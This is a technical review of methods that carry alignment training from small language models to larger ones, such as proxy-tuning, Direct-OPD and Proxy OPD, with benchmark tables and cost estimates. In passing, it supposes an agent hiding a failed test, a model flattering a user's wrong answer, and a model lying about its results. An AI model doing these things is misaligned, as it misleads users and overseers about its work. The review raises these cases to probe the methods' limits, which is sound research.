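TruthfulQA is a set of questions that people may answer by repeating common misconceptions. The steered model's answers were true more often than the large chat model's (92.3% against 85.8%) and informative slightly less often. Liu and colleagues instructed every chat model, including the one in the pair, to be honest and not to share false information. They didn't give the base models this instruction, so part of the steered model's improvement over the base model comes from the prompt. Answers became more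 truthful as α increased, but the share of informative answers peaked at α = 0.4, perhaps because stronger guidance makes the model decline more questions. The words that proxy-tuning boosted most included those in phrases such as "is a common myth" and "I cannot provide". These experiments don't test whether a model would admit that it had failed at a task, or contradict a user who had made a mistake.

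### Training one network to steer several models

Proxy-tuning runs three models at once. Lu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning*, reduce this to two by training a single "value network" to output the adjustment directly. They add its output to the scores of a small frozen base model and train the network so that the sum predicts the next token of example conversations. They can then attach the trained network to a larger base model. The network takes only the text so far as input. A version that also took the base model's probabilities did slightly better with the base model used in training but worse with a larger one.

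The guiding network has to be a full pretrained language model. A much smaller add-on picked up the style of an assistant but couldn't solve problems, and a network with 7 billion randomly initialised parameters also did far worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

The transfer worked fairly well for general conversation. Guided by a 7-billion-parameter model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model scored 6.56 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 7.08 after full fine-tuning on the same data. The transfer had a much weaker effect on safety. The table gives the percentage of toxic responses on ToxiGen.

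| Llama 2 base model | Full fine-tuning | With a 7B value network | With a 7B value network, penalised for large adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 49.8 | 58.3 | 45.2 |
| 13B | 5.0 | 56.8 | 39.1 |
| 70B | 0.0 | 43.6 | 27.5 |

The first column suggests a reason. The training data consisted of ordinary conversations with ChatGPT, and even full fine-tuning on them left the 7-billion-parameter model toxic half the time, although the larger models learned to avoid toxicity from the same data. A value network trained alongside the smallest model could therefore pass on little of that ability. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, started from a small chat model that Meta had already trained heavily for safety. Developers should probably confirm that a small model behaves well before using it to steer a larger one.

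The gap was smaller on TruthfulQA, where the 70-billion-parameter model scored 42.1 with the value network and 48.4 with full fine-tuning. With a 1.1-billion-parameter network attached to the 70-billion-parameter model, the penalty for large adjustments raised accuracy on school mathematics from 12.4% to 24.9%, but it also raised toxic responses from 42% to 70%. A developer who chose this setting for its effect on capabilities would have made the model much more toxic.

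### Letting the small model write the opening

*Well Begun is Half Done* (Song, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents Weak-to-Strong Decoding, in which a small aligned model starts a response and a large base model finishes it, without combining probabilities. Song, Wei and colleagues found that base models rarely rank a well-aligned opening highly among possible openings, but that once such an opening is in place, they predict the rest of the aligned response much more easily.

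The large model calculates the probability it would have given each token in the draft. It takes over at the first point where the geometric mean of these probabilities over six tokens reaches 0.8. If the draft starts with "Actually, 10% of 80 is 8, and", the large model might assign high enough probabilities by then to take over and calculate the remaining 5%.

Song and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO to write the drafts. With these drafts, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model's harmlessness win rate against reference responses, as judged by a reward model, rose from 48% to 98%, and its share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 48% to 86%. Scores on school mathematics and coding stayed about the same or rose slightly, and generation took 0.84 to 1.03 times as long per token as with the base models alone.

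The main comparison doesn't include the small model on its own, so it is hard to tell how much of this the large model contributed. On the harmlessness and truthfulness tests, drafts and full responses had the same 512-token limit, so the small model wrote the entire response if the large model never became confident enough. Stricter conditions for switching, which leave more of the writing to the small model, also improved results on general instructions.

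The mathematics results are better evidence that the two models did different jobs. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 77% on GSM8K alone, but when it drafted openings for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the pair scored 39%, close to Gemma's own 34%. The guided model usually takes over early on mathematics, so its ability largely determines the score.

In Weak-to-Strong Decoding, the small model guides only the start of the response, before the large model takes over. That may be enough for a refusal, which a model usually makes in its first sentence. But an agent that hides a failed test does so thousands of tokens into a task, long after the small model has stopped writing.

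### Steering at only a few tokens

Guidance may not be necessary at every token. Liu and colleagues found that proxy-tuning changed the most likely token at only 13.5% (mathematics) to 24.6% (ToxiGen) of positions. These changes were most common near the start of a response, but steering only the first few tokens didn't work well because the base model then tended to repeat itself endlessly.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, choose the tokens by the base model's uncertainty. At each position they calculate the entropy of its probabilities,

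E = −Σ *p* log *p*,

and steer only if this exceeds a threshold. A threshold of about 1.0 worked best across their models. The large model in the worked example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, has an entropy of 1.03 and would just qualify. With probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy would be 0.23 and the method would leave the model alone.

Hu and colleagues train a separate value model on the scores of an existing reward model, instead of using a before-and-after pair. The value model rates the base model's ten most likely next tokens, and each token's probability is multiplied by exp(β*V*), where *V* is its rating. A larger β here means stronger guidance, the reverse of its role in the KL penalty. The best results usually came from steering between 20% and 80% of tokens. Harmful requests needed more steering than ordinary ones, because the base models were more uncertain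 about how to respond to them.

GPT-4o rated the Qwen3-4B base model's responses to harmful requests 6.6 out of 10 on average. Steering every token raised this score to 9.6 and sparse steering raised it to 9.3, compared with 8.8 for the released post-trained model. On ordinary instructions, steering every token left the score at 7.2, while sparse steering raised it to 7.7. For the Llama-3.2-3B base model, sparse steering raised the score on harmful requests from 1.5 to 5.3, still far below the released model's 9.0. Each score is an average over only 100 prompts, so the small differences between sparse and full steering could be due to chance.

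In these comparisons, the value model was as large as the model it steered. Hu and colleagues also used a 4-billion-parameter value model to steer models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, and report that this worked well with even fewer interventions. These differences in size are still small compared with a step from 8 to 800 billion parameters.

Intervening only on high-entropy tokens can let dishonest answers through. Suppose a user asks a base model to confirm a wrong answer, and the model assigns a 95% probability to starting its response with "Yes". Its entropy is low, so the method won't intervene, even though confident flattery is a case where a developer would most want the guidance. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that some low-entropy tokens can strongly affect the rest of the response.

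### The same method for images and video

Image generators can use a similar pair. Many of them turn random noise into an image over a series of steps, and at each step the model outputs a velocity, the direction in which to change the image. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and Gong, 2026) describes a method called AlignGraft, which takes a small model's velocity after reward training and subtracts its velocity before that training. It then multiplies the difference by *w* and adds the result to a larger model's velocity.

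Xie and colleagues used a pair of 2.5-billion-parameter models to raise the GenEval score of the 8-billion-parameter Stable Diffusion 3.5 from 0.68 to 0.90. GenEval checks whether images contain the right objects in the right places. The small aligned model scored 0.93. As *w* increased, results on five of their six measures improved and then got worse, which they attribute to over-optimising the reward. The sixth, accuracy of text within images, levelled off. The method also worked for video models trained without a KL penalty, so the transfer may be useful even when the identity does not hold closely. These tests measured prompt following and visual appeal but did not measure safety.

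### Requirements and running costs

Proxy-tuning needs models that share a vocabulary, because it multiplies the probabilities of matching tokens, but a new generation often has a new tokenizer. Lu and colleagues tried translating between Llama 2's and Llama 3's vocabularies by matching tokens with similar spelling. Only one of their value networks produced acceptable text this way, and it did worse than a network that shared Llama 3's vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) solves this better by converting each model's predictions into probabilities for the next byte of text. This let a pair of 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models steer the Llama 3.1 8B base model, and the combination consistently outperformed both that model and the small post-trained one. Weak-to-Strong Decoding passes text between the models, so Song and colleagues could use their Llama-based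 drafter with a Gemma base model.

The developer also needs the large model's token probabilities. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* that methods that intervene during generation often need access to a model's internals, which rules out many closed models. Liu and colleagues could apply proxy-tuning to GPT-3.5 only on multiple-choice questions, because OpenAI's interface returned just the five most likely tokens and couldn't continue a partly written response. These restrictions matter less to a developer reusing its own alignment training, because it has full access to both generations of model.

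The extra computation is the larger obstacle. Running two 7-billion-parameter models alongside a 70-billion-parameter model adds 20% to the operations needed for each token. Two 8-billion-parameter models would add only 2% to a dense 800-billion-parameter model, but 40% to a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size that activates only 40 billion parameters per token.

Measured delays can be much longer than the added computation suggests. Liu and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model took 1.4 to 1.6 times as long to generate text with proxy-tuning, mostly because the method's three models ran one after another. Without any optimisation, Lu and colleagues' 1.1-billion-parameter value network added less than 2% to the operations but increased the time to generate 1,024 tokens from 40 to 75 seconds. Running the models in parallel on separate GPUs avoids most of the delay but requires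 more hardware.

Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding, in which the small post-trained model proposes several tokens and the other models check them all in one pass. This increased generation speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the output. The large post-trained model generated 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, though it could have used it too.

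The developer pays these costs for every token the model generates, so heavy use can eventually cancel the savings on training. The large model also remains an unaligned base model, and anyone who obtains its weights can run it without the guidance. Using the small pair's log-ratio to train the large model would avoid both problems, but it requires a training run.

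## Training a large model on what a small model learned

The main methods for training a large model on a small pair's log-ratio are variants of on-policy distillation, in which a model trains on its own responses, guided by another model's token probabilities.

In the ordinary form, the target model writes a response. The developer then runs the source model over it to find the probability that the source model would have given each token. Each token earns a reward of

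log π_source − log π_target.

Training therefore makes a token more likely if the source model gives it a higher probability than the target does, and less likely if the source gives it a lower one. Each token gets its own score, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score to a whole response.

Distilling a large model into a small one is established practice. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (Heo, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites the small models of Alibaba's Qwen3 family as an example. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek and Kimi among the developers that use the technique in large post-training runs.

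Cui and colleagues also studied what the target gains by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two stronger models of the same size, in separate runs. Its success rate rose on 91% of the mathematics problems it could already solve in one run and 84% in the other. But after drawing up to 1,024 responses to the disputed problems and checking solutions by hand, they found no problem that only the trained model could solve. If the same is true of behaviour, the method would have very little to reinforce in a target that never corrects the user's wrong percentage, unlike one that does so in one response out of ten.

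### Imitating a weaker model

Distilling a small model into a larger one can make the larger model worse. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained R1-Distill-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, to imitate the smaller JustRL-1.5B. Reinforcement learning had raised JustRL-1.5B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 28.5% to 51.3%. Imitating it lowered R1-Distill-7B's score from 56.7% to about 50%.

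The small model had clearly learned something useful, but its final probabilities also reflect everything a 1.5-billion-parameter model can't do. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, separate the two by splitting the reward into three terms:

log (π_after / π_target) = log (π_after / π_before) + log (π_before / π_start) − log (π_target / π_start).

Here "before" and "after" are the small model before and after its own training, and "start" is the target before this training. The first term is how training changed the small model. The second is how the two models already differed, and the third is how far the target has moved, which is zero at first. Even if training had not changed the small model, imitation would still pull the target toward it.

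Suppose a response to the percentage question can begin with either "Actually" or "Yes". Post-training raised the small model's probability of "Actually" from 20% to 40%, but the larger model starts at 60%. Training the larger model to imitate the small one gives "Actually" a reward of log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and pushes its probability down toward 40%, even though the small model had learned to correct users more often. The −0.41 is the sum of +0.69 for what post-training changed in the small model and −1.10 for the difference between the two models before that training. Applying only the change multiplies the larger model's probability of "Actually" by 2 and of "Yes" by 0.75. After rescaling so that the two sum to 1, the probability of "Actually" rises from 60% to 80%.

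Imitation can also reward mistakes. Heo and colleagues scored some deliberately wrong reasoning, including a claim that water turns into steam as it cools below freezing. Imitation gave parts of it positive rewards because the target model gave the wrong words an even lower probability than the source model did. The source model's own log-ratio was negative in the same places. This should happen more often when the target is the stronger model. For example, if the target gives a false step a probability of 0.1% and the weaker source gives it 1%, the step gets a reward of +2.3.

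In *Composing What Each Teacher Learned*, Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) found that, with a 7-billion-parameter source and a 1.5-billion-parameter target, the earlier difference between the models pulled on the target about twice as strongly as what the source had learned. Removing the pull from that difference made the target learn faster from one source. It also raised average mathematics accuracy by 4.1 points with three sources, but had little effect with two. Because the transfer was from a larger model to a smaller one, these results support the Xu team's account of the problem but don't show that the fix works in the other direction. Xu and colleagues also point out that the log-ratio carries the source's changes in style and calibration along with its new abilities.

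### Using only the change as a reward

Two groups published nearly the same remedy in July 2026. Feng and colleagues call theirs Direct-OPD. Fu and colleagues call theirs Proxy OPD, and revised their paper in November. Both methods work as follows:

1. Train a small model with reinforcement learning and keep its weights from before and after.
2. Have the target write responses to a set of prompts.
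3. Run both versions of the small model over those responses and calculate the log-ratio of possible next tokens at each position.
4. Update the target to favour tokens with high log-ratios, with a KL penalty for moving away from its own starting point.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the updated target.

If λ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible result at each position is

π_target ∝ π_start · (π_after / π_before)^(1/λ).

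With λ = 1, these are the probabilities that proxy-tuning calculates during generation. Training instead adjusts the target's weights so that it produces these probabilities itself, as far as it can learn them. Halving λ has the same effect as doubling proxy-tuning's strength α.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary on-policy distillation is already a form of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The reward is the source's log-ratio against a third model, and the penalty measures the target's distance from that same model. The two have equal weight, so the third model cancels out and could be any model. Direct-OPD and Proxy OPD differ from ordinary distillation because they measure the reward from the small model's starting point and the penalty from the target's starting point, so the two reference models do not cancel.

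Feng and colleagues justify the reward with the identity that links log-ratios to rewards. That identity assumes training with a KL penalty, but both groups trained their own small models without one, so the case for these methods rests mostly on their results.

### Which tokens to score, and how far to move

Direct-OPD uses top-*k* scoring with *k* = 16: it scores the target's 16 most likely tokens at each position and weights each log-ratio by the target's probability for that token. Scoring only the token the target wrote would give no direct information about the alternatives, such as "Actually" when the response begins with "Yes". The limit of 16 also excludes very unlikely tokens, whose ratios can be huge and meaningless. For example, a token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in a million has a log-ratio of 6.9, though neither version of the small model is likely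 to write it.

The results depend heavily on the KL coefficient, λ. Fu and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on log-ratios from two smaller Qwen3 models and varied λ. The table gives average accuracy in percent on eight mathematics benchmarks.

| Source model | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1.0 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.0 | 27.5 | 37.0 | 33.6 |
| 4B | 30.9 | 44.9 | 38.7 | – |

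With the smaller source, too weak a penalty left the model unable to solve any of the problems. With the 4-billion-parameter source, removing the penalty had the same effect. The smaller source also needed a stronger penalty to reach its best result. This table doesn't show the right penalty for a much bigger gap between the two models, so a developer in that position might have to search for it on the large model.

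Feng and colleagues explain that a weak penalty is dangerous because the target, as it moves away from its starting point, can begin to write text that neither version of the small model would have produced. Both versions then give the tokens in that text very low probabilities, and the ratio between those probabilities is mostly noise. A penalty that is too strong stops the target from learning.

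No single coefficient suits every pair of small and target models, because the size of the log-ratio depends on how far reinforcement learning pushed the small model, regardless of the target. Direct-OPD therefore adjusts the coefficient during training, raising it by 1% whenever the average log-ratio of the target's likely tokens is positive, lowering it by 1% when the average is negative, and keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5.

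The average log-ratio during training isn't a reliable sign that the transfer is working. In some of Feng and colleagues' runs, it rose while accuracy on AIME problems got worse. A developer therefore needs a separate test of what the large model was supposed to learn from the small one, and such a test is easy to devise for mathematics but much harder for honesty.

Direct-OPD also trains on short responses of at most 2,048 tokens, although Feng and colleagues tested the models on responses of up to about 32,000 tokens. With Qwen3-1.7B as the target, 40 steps of training on 2,048-token responses gave 48.8% accuracy, compared with 45.6% for responses about three times as long. The longer responses moved the target further in the small model's direction, but the extra movement apparently wasn't useful. Feng and colleagues suspect that the small pair's scores become unreliable late in a response,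 where the text looks least like what the small models would write. Training on the openings of responses still changed the target's preferences across roughly 16,000 tokens.

Proxy OPD worked with training responses of up to 16,384 tokens, so responses don't always need to be short. Short responses would also be a poor fit for bad behaviour that appears only late in a long task.

Cui and colleagues show that a source model's scores can be badly wrong on unfamiliar text. They used ordinary imitation to train the Qwen3-1.7B base model, with Qwen3-4B as the source. Afterwards, 99% of the target's responses reached the length limit and 38% were severely repetitive. The source's own responses almost never reached the limit and showed no severe repetition, but it gave high scores to long, repetitive text when the target wrote it. Excluding responses that reached the limit from the training raised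 accuracy by about 3 points. A small model that behaves well may therefore still give unreliable scores to a larger model's responses.

### Direct-OPD's results

Feng and colleagues used the change from R1-Distill-1.5B to JustRL-1.5B to train three targets. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Model | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after | AIME 2025 before | AIME 2025 after |
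|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small source (reinforcement learning) | 28.5 | 51.3 | 24.0 | 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 | 58.3 | 36.8 | 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 | 63.1 | 40.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 | 77.6 | 65.6 | 68.8 |

The last two models improved even though they were already better than the trained source, but their gains were much smaller than the source's own. Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so Qwen3-4B's 5.1-point gain on the 2024 test amounts to about one and a half more correct answers per attempt at the whole set.

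The improvement doesn't seem to come from copying the small model. Feng and colleagues compared the tokens to which each model assigned the highest probability, and the Qwen3 targets stayed fairly different from the small model throughout training. The method also isn't tied to a single source. A second source pair, from another developer, raised AIME 2024 scores from 48.3% to 59.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 56.3% to 61.2% for R1-Distill-7B. That source scored 72.5% after its own training, however, so this result doesn't show a weak model improving a stronger one.

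Feng and colleagues also compared transfer with training the 7-billion-parameter model directly by reinforcement learning. For the same number of steps, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model and transferring the change to the larger one gave better results on AIME 2025. Transfer helped less when the small model had trained for only 300 steps than when it had trained for 900 or more. Both sizes used the same training settings, and settings tuned for the larger model might have narrowed the gap.

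The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B on two sources in sequence, 300 steps with the JustRL pair and 300 with the second pair, and report that the gains from both accumulated. A developer could presumably combine what models learned in separate training runs this way. But both sources covered competition mathematics, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model trained first to, say, admit mistakes would still do so after a second stage on mathematics.

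Feng and colleagues note that the method can fail if the small model's improvement isn't meaningful on the text the target writes, and that the best response length and KL strength vary between model pairs. They tested the method only on mathematics.

### Proxy OPD's results

Fu and colleagues also tested code and instruction following. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on each area separately, then transferred each change to Qwen3-8B. The table gives average scores in percent.

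| Model | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B before training | 17.3 | 24.1 | 30.6 |
| 1.7B after reinforcement learning | 25.5 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| 8B imitating the 1.7B | 28.3 | 35.8 | 47.7 |
| 8B with Proxy OPD from the 1.7B | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 46.5 | 29.9 | 56.1 |
| 8B imitating the 4B | 43.6 | 31.9 | 54.3 |
| 8B with Proxy OPD from the 4B | 47.5 | 35.3 | 56.3 |

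Proxy OPD beat imitation in five of the six comparisons. The exception was instruction following with the smaller source, where the 8-billion-parameter target ended up slightly worse than its 1.7-billion-parameter source. With the larger source, the target barely outperformed its source on mathematics and instruction following. The target clearly surpassed both sources only on code. Of the three areas, instruction following is the closest to alignment training, although a model can follow instructions perfectly and still lie about its results.

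The large gains in mathematics may have come partly from Proxy OPD teaching the 8-billion-parameter model to use reasoning that it had already learned. Fu and colleagues ran the Qwen3 models in a mode that skips long reasoning, and in that mode the 4-billion-parameter model scored 23.2% on AIME 2024 before training. The same model started at 72.5% in Feng and colleagues' experiments.

Subtracting the old model also explains only part of the log-ratio's advantage over imitation. When Fu and colleagues added the same KL penalty to imitation of the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the target's AIME 2024 score rose from 41.0% to 46.2%. Using the log-ratio instead of imitation raised it to 50.8%. So about half of the advantage on this test came from the penalty, which keeps the target near its starting point and doesn't require the small model's earlier weights.

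To check whether the small model's change resembles what the large model would learn itself, Fu and colleagues trained the large, 8-billion-parameter model directly with 400 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics. They then calculated the large model's log-ratio for each token in 2,048 responses and compared it with the two transferred rewards. Within a typical response, its correlation was 0.637 with the small model's log-ratio and 0.465 with the imitation reward.

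With a correlation of 0.637, the small model's log-ratio accounts for about 40% of the variation in the large model's. The advantage over imitation nearly disappears when the comparison uses only the order of the tokens' scores (correlations of 0.319 and 0.287). This suggests that the two models' log-ratios match mainly on a few tokens with large changes, and much less on the rest. Both models came from the same family and were trained on the same kind of problems, so the match is probably closer than it would be between generations.

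### From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3

One experiment by Fu and colleagues closely resembles the situation of a developer with a new model generation. The source pair was Qwen2.5-7B, an older base model, and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a mathematics model that another team built from it. The target was Qwen3-8B, and scores were averaged over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Average accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.7 |
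| Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 45.2 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-8B imitating Skywork | 44.1 |
| Qwen3-8B after 400 steps of reinforcement learning | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B with Proxy OPD from the Qwen2.5 pair | 52.5 |

The new model improved more from what the old model had learned than from its own reinforcement learning, and it scored 7 points higher than the old specialist. This is good evidence that a log-ratio can still be useful across model generations.

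This result is much weaker evidence that transfer beats direct training. Skywork's developers had used several datasets and training methods, whereas the direct run had 400 steps on one dataset. The change transferred from the older model therefore reflected more, and more varied, training, and the comparison doesn't show how Qwen3-8B would have performed if it had received that training itself. The scores for direct training are also hard to interpret. In the tables, transfer from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model beats the same direct run by 47.5 to 44.5. Yet Fu and colleagues write elsewhere that the direct run produced a better signal than small models trained for 500 steps, and that the 4-billion-parameter model needed 1,200 steps to do slightly better than the direct run.

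The two generations were also unusually compatible because they were nearly the same size and shared a vocabulary, which Proxy OPD requires. Xu and colleagues translated a log-ratio between two different tokenizers, and mathematics scores rose by a further 3.3 points, but the target model was small and there was no matched comparison.

### Combining mathematics, code and instruction following

A developer would normally want to transfer several kinds of training at once. Fu and colleagues used the three 1.7-billion-parameter specialists to train one 8-billion-parameter target, matching each batch of prompts to the specialist for its area.

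| Proxy OPD training | Mathematics | Code | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each area separately | 36.6 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| All three together | 37.8 | 41.0 | 38.8 |

Mathematics and code improved slightly, but instruction following lost almost half of its gain. Instruction following was also weaker under joint imitation, scoring 36.2 compared with 47.7 when trained alone.

A possible explanation, according to Fu and colleagues, is that the mathematics and code specialists gave similar signals, which together may have outweighed the signal from the instruction-following specialist. When the researchers ran all three on the same text, the mathematics and code specialists agreed on about 94% of tokens, but the instruction-following specialist agreed with either of them on only about 78%.

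This could be a serious problem for alignment training, because the same model also gets a great deal of training in mathematics and code. If changes in behaviour conflict with capability training in the same way, combined benchmark averages could rise while the behaviour gets worse. Giving behavioural prompts more weight might correct the problem, but this experiment doesn't test that.

### Transferring preference training

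The experiments closest to alignment training use small models that learned from preferences. Zhu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization*, used a simpler method that needs no new responses from the target. They took a fixed set of responses and trained the target so that its own log-ratio would match the small model's. For each response, training minimises

(γ log [π_target / π_start] − log [π_after / π_before])² / length.

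One study applied DPO to the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 chat model and transferred the change to the 7-billion-parameter version. The main test was Arena-Hard, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers to difficult requests with those of an early GPT-4. The larger model's win rate rose from 39.7% to 49.6% with the transferred change, but was 39.3% when DPO was applied to it directly. The small model's own win rate had risen only from 2.4% to 4.0%.

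Zhu and colleagues say they can't explain why the larger model gained so much more than the small one. Part of the reason may be that they set γ to 0.1, which trains the larger model toward a change ten times as large as the small model's. When they used a 7-billion-parameter model as its own source, γ = 1 gave a win rate of 10.9%, close to DPO's 11.2%, while γ = 0.1 raised the win rate to 15.3%.

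In the Llama results, DPO lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's win rate from 12.6% to 11.2%, yet transferring this change raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate from 48.3% to 57.2%. A small model's own score therefore appears to be a poor guide to how its log-ratio will affect a larger model.

Two other tests relate more closely to harmlessness and honesty. In one, the small pair learned from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless conversations, and a judge chose the response that better avoided harm while answering appropriately. The target beat the reference responses 62% of the time after transfer, compared with 58% after direct DPO and 39% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The gap between transfer and DPO is about as large as the uncertainty in the scores. In the other test, the 7-billion-parameter chat model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 41% to 47%. These results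 are encouraging, but one judge's preferences and a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions cover little of what developers mean by honesty. Zhu and colleagues state that they didn't consider safety or honesty when they designed the method.

The target model also needs some post-training first. Zhu and colleagues transferred the whole difference between the small base model and its chat version directly to the large base model, but the large model's Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. Feng and colleagues' targets had all already been post-trained. A developer with a new base model should therefore expect to run supervised fine-tuning before using one of these methods.

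*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) uses the log-ratio to generate better training data. When the small model generates a response, the method favours tokens that DPO made more likely, as long as the trained small model gives them at least a tenth of the probability of its most likely token. The target model first learns to reproduce these responses, then goes through DPO with the small model's response as preferred and its own as rejected in each pair. Only text passes between the models, so they don't need to share a vocabulary.

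With 3-billion-parameter sources, this method raised the average win rate on two instruction-following tests from 35% to 53% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27% to 42% for Llama 3 8B. Fine-tuning Qwen on the trained small model's ordinary responses raised its win rate only to 36%, so most of Qwen's gain came from emphasising the change. Sources from the other model family worked about as well.

The same paper also tested Zhu and colleagues' method, which lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average from 35% to 26%. But the researchers used the small model's own responses instead of the outside responses the method normally trains on, a change they acknowledge would make it perform worse. This isn't a fair test of the original method, though it suggests that the choice of responses matters.

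*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports higher win rates but little change in truthfulness, with both targets' TruthfulQA scores moving by less than 0.2 points. The method also assumes, without checking each pair, that the small model's response is better than the target's. If the small model is more polite but more often wrong, the target would learn to prefer polite responses even when they are wrong.

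Transfer also weakened as the size gap between the two models grew. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 source helped a 7-billion-parameter target much more than a 1.5-billion-parameter source did. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest the same. When they replaced their 1.5-billion-parameter source with one of 0.5 billion, the target's Arena-Hard score fell from 49.6% to 45.0%. The target was still only 14 times the size of the smaller source.

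A developer might be able to handle a larger difference in model size in stages, by transferring the change to a medium-sized model and then using that model's change to train the largest one. Fu and colleagues tried a small version of this, passing the 4-billion-parameter model's mathematics training through a 1.7-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter target. The target reached 43.9%, compared with 47.5% for direct transfer, so most of the gain remained. But the middle model was the smallest of the three, so the experiment did not test stages of increasing size. Each stage would also need another model and its own choice of KL penalty.

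## Working out when reuse saves money

Transferring a small model's training to a larger one adds the cost of training the small model first. Whether reuse saves money depends on how much that run costs, how much each transfer saves, and how many larger models reuse the same small model's training.

### The break-even number

Let T_RL be the cost of training one target directly with reinforcement learning, T_explore the cost of training the source model, and T_transfer the cost of one transfer. For N targets,

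direct training costs N × T_RL,

reuse costs T_explore + N × T_transfer.

Each transfer saves T_RL − T_transfer, so the break-even number is

T_explore / (T_RL − T_transfer), rounded up.

Reuse never saves money if a transfer costs as much as direct training. If the source model already exists, its training cost no longer affects the decision, so reuse saves money from the first target as long as a transfer is cheaper than direct training.

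### Proxy OPD's measurements

Fu and colleagues timed each part of Proxy OPD on the same eight A100 GPUs. Training the 8-billion-parameter target directly for 400 steps took 165.43 hours. Training the 4-billion-parameter source took 192.99 hours for 500 steps and 459.34 hours for 1,200. A transfer took 25.37 hours on average, about 15% of the direct training time, so each transfer saves about 140 hours.

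Dividing the length of each source run by that saving gives 1.4 and 3.3. Reuse therefore saves time overall when there are at least two targets with the shorter source run, or at least four with the longer one. The table shows total hours.

| Targets | Direct training | Reuse, 500-step source | Reuse, 1,200-step source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 165 | 218 | 485 |
| 2 | 331 | 244 | 510 |
| 3 | 496 | 269 | 535 |
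| 4 | 662 | 294 | 561 |

For a single target, reuse with the shorter source run takes 32% more hours than direct training, and reuse with the longer run takes almost three times as many. For four targets, reuse with the longer run takes 560.8 hours in total, 15% less than the 661.7 hours for direct training. The four-target totals are projections that assume every target takes as long as the one Fu and colleagues timed.

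The fair break-even number could be either two or four, because Fu and colleagues' results conflict on whether the 500-step source was enough to match direct training.

Either way, the amounts are small. At $2 per GPU-hour, saving 101 hours on eight GPUs is worth about $1,600, which would pay for about 11 hours of work at the $150 per hour that Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers. A shorter wait may matter more to a developer. The source run can finish before the new base model exists, so the new model would need only 25 hours of training on these GPUs instead of 165.

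### Why Direct-OPD saves money on the first target

Feng and colleagues report a much better result for Direct-OPD. Their 1,500-step run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model took about 160 hours on 32 A100s, and reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model took about 320 hours. The Direct-OPD transfer took about 4 hours on eight A100s. Because the runs used different numbers of GPUs, the table compares the two studies in GPU-hours. It assumes the 7-billion-parameter run also used 32 GPUs, as the comparison implies.

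| GPU-hours | Proxy OPD, 4B to 8B | Direct-OPD, 1.5B to 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training the source | 1,544 or 3,675 | 5,120 |
| One transfer | 203 | 32 |
| Training the target directly | 1,323 | 10,240 |
| Reuse for one target, relative to direct training | 132% or 293% | 50% |

The main difference is how much cheaper the source model was to train. By the 10N estimate, a training step on a 4-billion-parameter model should take half as much compute as one on an 8-billion-parameter model. But Fu and colleagues measured 23.2 minutes per step for the smaller model and 24.8 for the larger, a difference of only 6%. One likely reason is that GPUs spend much of each step waiting for the longest responses, which could reach 16,384 tokens in both models. The smaller model may also have written longer responses. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, the source was almost five times smaller than the target,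 and its training took half as long.

Fu and colleagues also trained their source for more steps than their target, while Feng and colleagues compared equal numbers of steps. At 23.2 minutes per step, the 4-billion-parameter source would have had to finish within about 360 steps to save money on the first target. The number of steps a source needs seems to vary widely. In another of Feng and colleagues' experiments, training a 1.7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps was enough for a 4-billion-parameter target to match direct training on one mathematics test.

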